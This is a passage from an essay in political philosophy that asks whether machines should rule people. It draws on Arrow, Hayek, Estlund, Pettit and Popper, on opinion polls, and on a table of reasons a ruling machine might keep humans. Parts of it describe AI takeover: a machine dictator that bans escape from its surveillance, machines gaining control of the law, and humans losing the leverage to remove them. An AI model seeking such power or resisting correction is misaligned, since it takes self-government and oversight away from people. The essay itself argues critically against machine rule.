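| Chloe | Forest | Farmland | Reservoir |

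Ana and Chloe prefer farmland to a reservoir, so farmland wins that vote by two to one. Ana and Ben prefer a reservoir to a forest. Ben and Chloe prefer a forest to farmland. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whatever the machine chooses, two of the three voters would prefer something else.

Whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the result. If the voters first choose between farmland and a reservoir, farmland wins and then loses to the forest. If they start with the reservoir and the forest, the reservoir wins and then loses to farmland. If they start with the forest and farmland, the forest wins and then loses to the reservoir. A machine that set the order could get any of the three results while obeying the majority at every step.

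The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. Arrow considered rules that take any possible set of individual rankings and produce a group ranking with no circles in it. He asked for three further things:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
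- How the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

No rule meets all of these conditions. A points system, for example, fails the second. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, all three uses of the valley get three points. If Ben then moves the forest above the reservoir, the forest has four points and farmland still has three. The group now prefers the forest to farmland, although nobody has changed their mind about those two.

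More computing power can't overcome Arrow's theorem, because the proof covers every possible rule. But the theorem applies to parliaments as much as to machines, so it isn't a reason to prefer human rulers. It also doesn't show that circles are common. If each of the three voters picked one of the six possible rankings at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a circle. The theorem does show that "do what the people want" is an incomplete instruction, and that whoever completes it makes some choices that the people's rankings don't settle.

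A machine might do better by measuring how strongly people feel, which Arrow's rules ignore. Suppose it scores each option from 0 to 10 for each person. Ana gives farmland 10, the reservoir 5 and the forest 0. Ben gives the reservoir 10, the forest 9 and farmland 0. Chloe gives the forest 10, farmland 2 and the reservoir 0. The forest wins with 19 points, ahead of the reservoir with 15 and farmland with 12. But Ana may have far more at stake than the others, because her living depends on the valley. If her scores count double, farmland has 22 points, the reservoir 20 and the forest 19, which reverses the order. Better instruments might show how upset Ana would be, but not how much her distress should count against Ben's.

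### Knowledge that nobody has collected

The economist Friedrich Hayek raised a different difficulty in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Much of what a planner would need to know is scattered among millions of people, who each know something about a particular place and time, such as which machine is idle or which ship is half empty. Hayek argued that prices let people use this knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why.

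Later writers thought computers would make this objection obsolete. The economist Oskar Lange wrote in the 1960s that a computer could solve the equations of a whole economy in less than a second, and that the market was a slow calculating device from before the electronic age. Chen's network would go further by recording people's positions, voices and reactions, and by assigning each person a program to arrange their day. But Chen also asks what information the machines need and how to collect it, which is the problem Hayek raised.

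If machines did all the work, they would hold much of the knowledge that Hayek had in mind. The machine running the half-empty ship, for example, could report the free space immediately. So Hayek's argument about production is weaker against an automated economy than against a human planning office. But the same reasoning still applies to what people want. Someone may not know until she has to choose whether she would give up her garden for a shorter journey to see her sister. She may also have a reason to lie. If a machine asks 50 towns how badly each needs a new bridge and then builds ten, each town has a reason to say that its need is desperate. People have less reason to exaggerate when they have to pay for what they choose.

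A machine government could meet much of Hayek's objection by keeping markets and letting people buy what they like. But this would leave out decisions that people have to make together, such as whether to go to war or how much to protect a river. People form opinions on such questions partly by arguing about them, so a machine that predicted the outcome of the debate and skipped it would be relying on opinions that people hadn't yet formed.

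### Being right and having the right

Even a machine with an excellent goal and all the knowledge it needed might have no right to govern. Estlund's argument against rule by experts is that knowing what is best for people doesn't by itself give someone authority over them, and this would apply to a machine too. A doctor may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, for example, but she has no right to control his diet.

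The usual reply is that people often have to obey someone who knows better. Estlund discusses a flight attendant who, after a crash, tells an uninjured passenger to help with the wounded. He thinks the passenger has to do as she says even if he never agreed to it, because refusing would be wrong. A supporter of machine rule could say the same about a machine that would end war and famine. But the attendant's authority lasts an hour and the passenger can see what it is for, whereas a machine government would last indefinitely and decide matters where people disagree about the goal itself, as Ana, Ben and Chloe do. Someone can therefore refuse such a government without denying that it is competent.

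Many people seem to reason this way. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about democracy. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to make their community's decisions for them, and 8.4% wanted another person to do so. About half preferred an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided. Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives. If the same people answered both questions, around a third thought an AI could decide better than their politicians but still didn't choose to have it decide for them. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One widely shared reason was that the people affected should decide.

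These figures come from an online panel in which 67% were under 35, and CIP says it isn't a nationally representative poll. The project has also published conflicting results. Its research director, Zarinah Agnew, reports that 37% said AI could make better decisions for them than their government could, while CIP's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for a similar statement about local representatives. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives 58% as the share who trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, so one figure may be listed under the wrong question.

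Some of the reluctance may be ordinary distrust. In a March 2026 poll of Americans, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most people would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. Reading a scan doesn't involve anyone's right to govern, so these people may not have believed that the AI would be more accurate. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adult citizens how much they trusted AI to "make unbiased decisions", which Chen expects machines to do. 8% said a great deal and 24% a fair amount. For "ethical decisions" the figures were 5% and 18%.

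### How the question changes the answer

One poll that seems to show considerable support for machine rule used a question that encouraged people to say yes. In Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), a survey of 1,496 likely US voters under 40, interviewers first said that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of their officials, agencies and politicians. They then asked whether, if AI continued to improve, respondents would take power from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI system "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions". Of the respondents, 41% supported this and 49% opposed it. Another question described giving AI control of the world's largest militaries as a way to reduce deaths in war, and 35% supported this. The interviewers mentioned no risks in either question.

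Americans of all ages were much less keen when the question was neutral. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) asked in June 2025 whether AI should have a big role, a small role or none in "making decisions about how to govern the country". Sixty percent said none, and 27% accepted some role. The survey had 5,023 respondents, according to New Space Economy's *New Poll* (2025). The contrast with Rasmussen's 41% is even greater because the 27% includes people who would accept only a small role. Part of the gap must come from Rasmussen's younger sample, though. Most of Pew's respondents were happy for AI to look for fraud in benefit claims.

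Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a poll sponsored by the Heartland Institute, which opposes the idea. In it, Donald Kendal, who directs the institute's Emerging Issues Center, says that young people are willing to hand control to AI because existing institutions have disappointed them. Surveys elsewhere don't fit this explanation well. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara's *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025) reports surveys of 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. Those who trusted their government were more willing to accept AI in parliament, perhaps because they trusted the government to keep it under control. In both countries, more people supported AI that helped members of parliament than AI that made decisions in their place, and resistance to AI making the decisions was especially strong in the UK.

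*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment from 2020 that found a similar difference. People considered fully automatic decisions illegitimate but objected less when AI supported a human official. Even so, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of participants approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in political decisions and politicians the rest.

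Voters have been less supportive of AI candidates. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people, a candidate campaigned as an "AI Mayor" but lost support from one election to the next, and the project received only 516 votes in 2022. We can learn little from these results about what people would do if machines had governed a neighbouring country well for 20 years. But they suggest that if machines came to rule soon, few people would have knowingly chosen it, as Kaczynski also expected.

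### A kind master

Even if people chose machine rule and the machine was kind, Pettit would still say that it dominated them, because it could interfere in their lives and they couldn't check it. His example is the marriage in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald adores his wife Nora and lets her do almost anything she likes, but the law and custom of the time let him stop her whenever he chooses, so she has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit considers her unfree even when Torvald would refuse her nothing.

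A supporter of machine rule can answer that most people already have masters. A maid may depend on her employer's temper, and a shopkeeper on a policeman who expects a bribe. A machine that had no moods and enforced the law equally might free both. This is a serious argument for people who live under corrupt or violent governments. But machine rule would replace many small masters, whom people can sometimes escape or play off against each other, with one that nobody could escape.

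Pettit thinks a government doesn't dominate its citizens if they share control over it on equal terms. But people who had that kind of control over a machine could reverse its decisions or replace it, so by the definition used here it wouldn't be ruling them. A machine that rules people and has ends of its own therefore always dominates them. If it has no ends of its own, "master" may be the wrong word, as it is for the trading system that nobody dares to switch off, but the people under it still can't correct its mistakes.

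The philosopher Karl Popper thought that philosophers since Plato had been misled by asking who should rule, and that the important question in politics was how to get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. His point applies especially to machines, because someone has to choose their goals. An elected government with a foolish policy may last five years, but if the builders of a machine ruler left something that mattered out of its goals, such as privacy or the interests of people not yet born, the omission could last as long as the machine. Letting people change the goals would solve this, but the machine would then no longer rule.

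### Why keep people at all?

A machine needs a reason to be kind. If machines do all the work, a rational ruler might ask what purpose people serve, and how well people live would depend a good deal on the answer.

| Why the machine keeps people | Their likely position | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| It values their happiness | Pampered pets | An easier way to produce happiness |
| It values their choices | Free in private life, perhaps in public life too | A conflict between their choices and another of its goals |
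| A law binds it | Citizens or subjects, depending on who can change the law | The machine gains control of the law |
| It has made a bargain with them | A protected minority with a treaty | People lose whatever they had to bargain with |
| It needs them | Workers or livestock | A substitute |
| They cost it very little | Inhabitants of a reserve | A better use for the land |

A machine that valued happiness could raise it by changing people as well as their circumstances, so happiness is a less safe goal for a ruler than it sounds. If five people in 100 are miserable because they have no say in anything, it may be easier to medicate them than to let them take part in government. In the passage that Joy quoted, the soft-hearted elite likewise gives "treatment" to people who are dissatisfied. The passage's comparison of people with domestic animals fits this case best, because a good owner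 wants a dog to be content but doesn't ask it where the family should live.

A machine that valued people's choices would give them more freedom. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a benevolent machine dictator that has ended poverty and disease and has divided the Earth into sectors with different laws, so that the pious can live in one and pleasure-seekers in another. It bans weapons, rival superintelligences and any attempt to avoid its surveillance. People can move freely between sectors, but many are dissatisfied because they have no say in humanity's future. A machine that also valued that kind of choice would let people vote it out of office.

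Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* suggests that law and the need for customers would restrain machines. The essay compares future machines to corporations, which care for nobody but mostly obey the law and sell people what they want. The first superintelligent machines would be expensive to run, so they would have to earn money by serving customers, and would do so "at least for a while". The essay expects machines at the head of governments to be much more dangerous, because governments write their own laws. This is a good reason not to count on law to restrain a machine that rules. The need for human customers would also shrink as machines came to own more of the economy and traded with one another.

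As machines take over the work, they need people less, and people lose bargaining power. Butler's machines treated people well because they needed people to repair them, just as a farmer looks after a cow while it gives milk. People might keep some leverage by controlling the power supply or the chip factories, but only if they could run them without the machines' help. A bargain made while people still had that leverage would do little to protect them after they lost it, unless something forced the machines to comply with it.

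Supporting people could come to take a tiny share of the economy's output. If they used 10% of it at first, and their consumption stayed the same while output grew by 20% a year, they would be using about 0.3% after 20 years. A machine that cared about people even slightly might be willing to give up that much. One that didn't care at all would have no reason to, and one with an unlimited goal could always find another use for their land. A machine that wanted people only as a curiosity, or to study them, might keep just a few thousand on a reserve, even if supporting everyone took very little.

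None of these reasons guarantees that people would be citizens. People could be sure of that only while they could change the law and remove whoever enforced it, and then machines wouldn't rule them. So for anyone who thinks self-government is essential to a good life, step 6 is true however well the machines behave. Someone who cares only about welfare would have to compare the machines with the government people would otherwise have. A woman whose children are starving under a dictator might reasonably prefer Tegmark's sectors, but she would also be choosing for her grandchildren, who couldn't reverse her decision.
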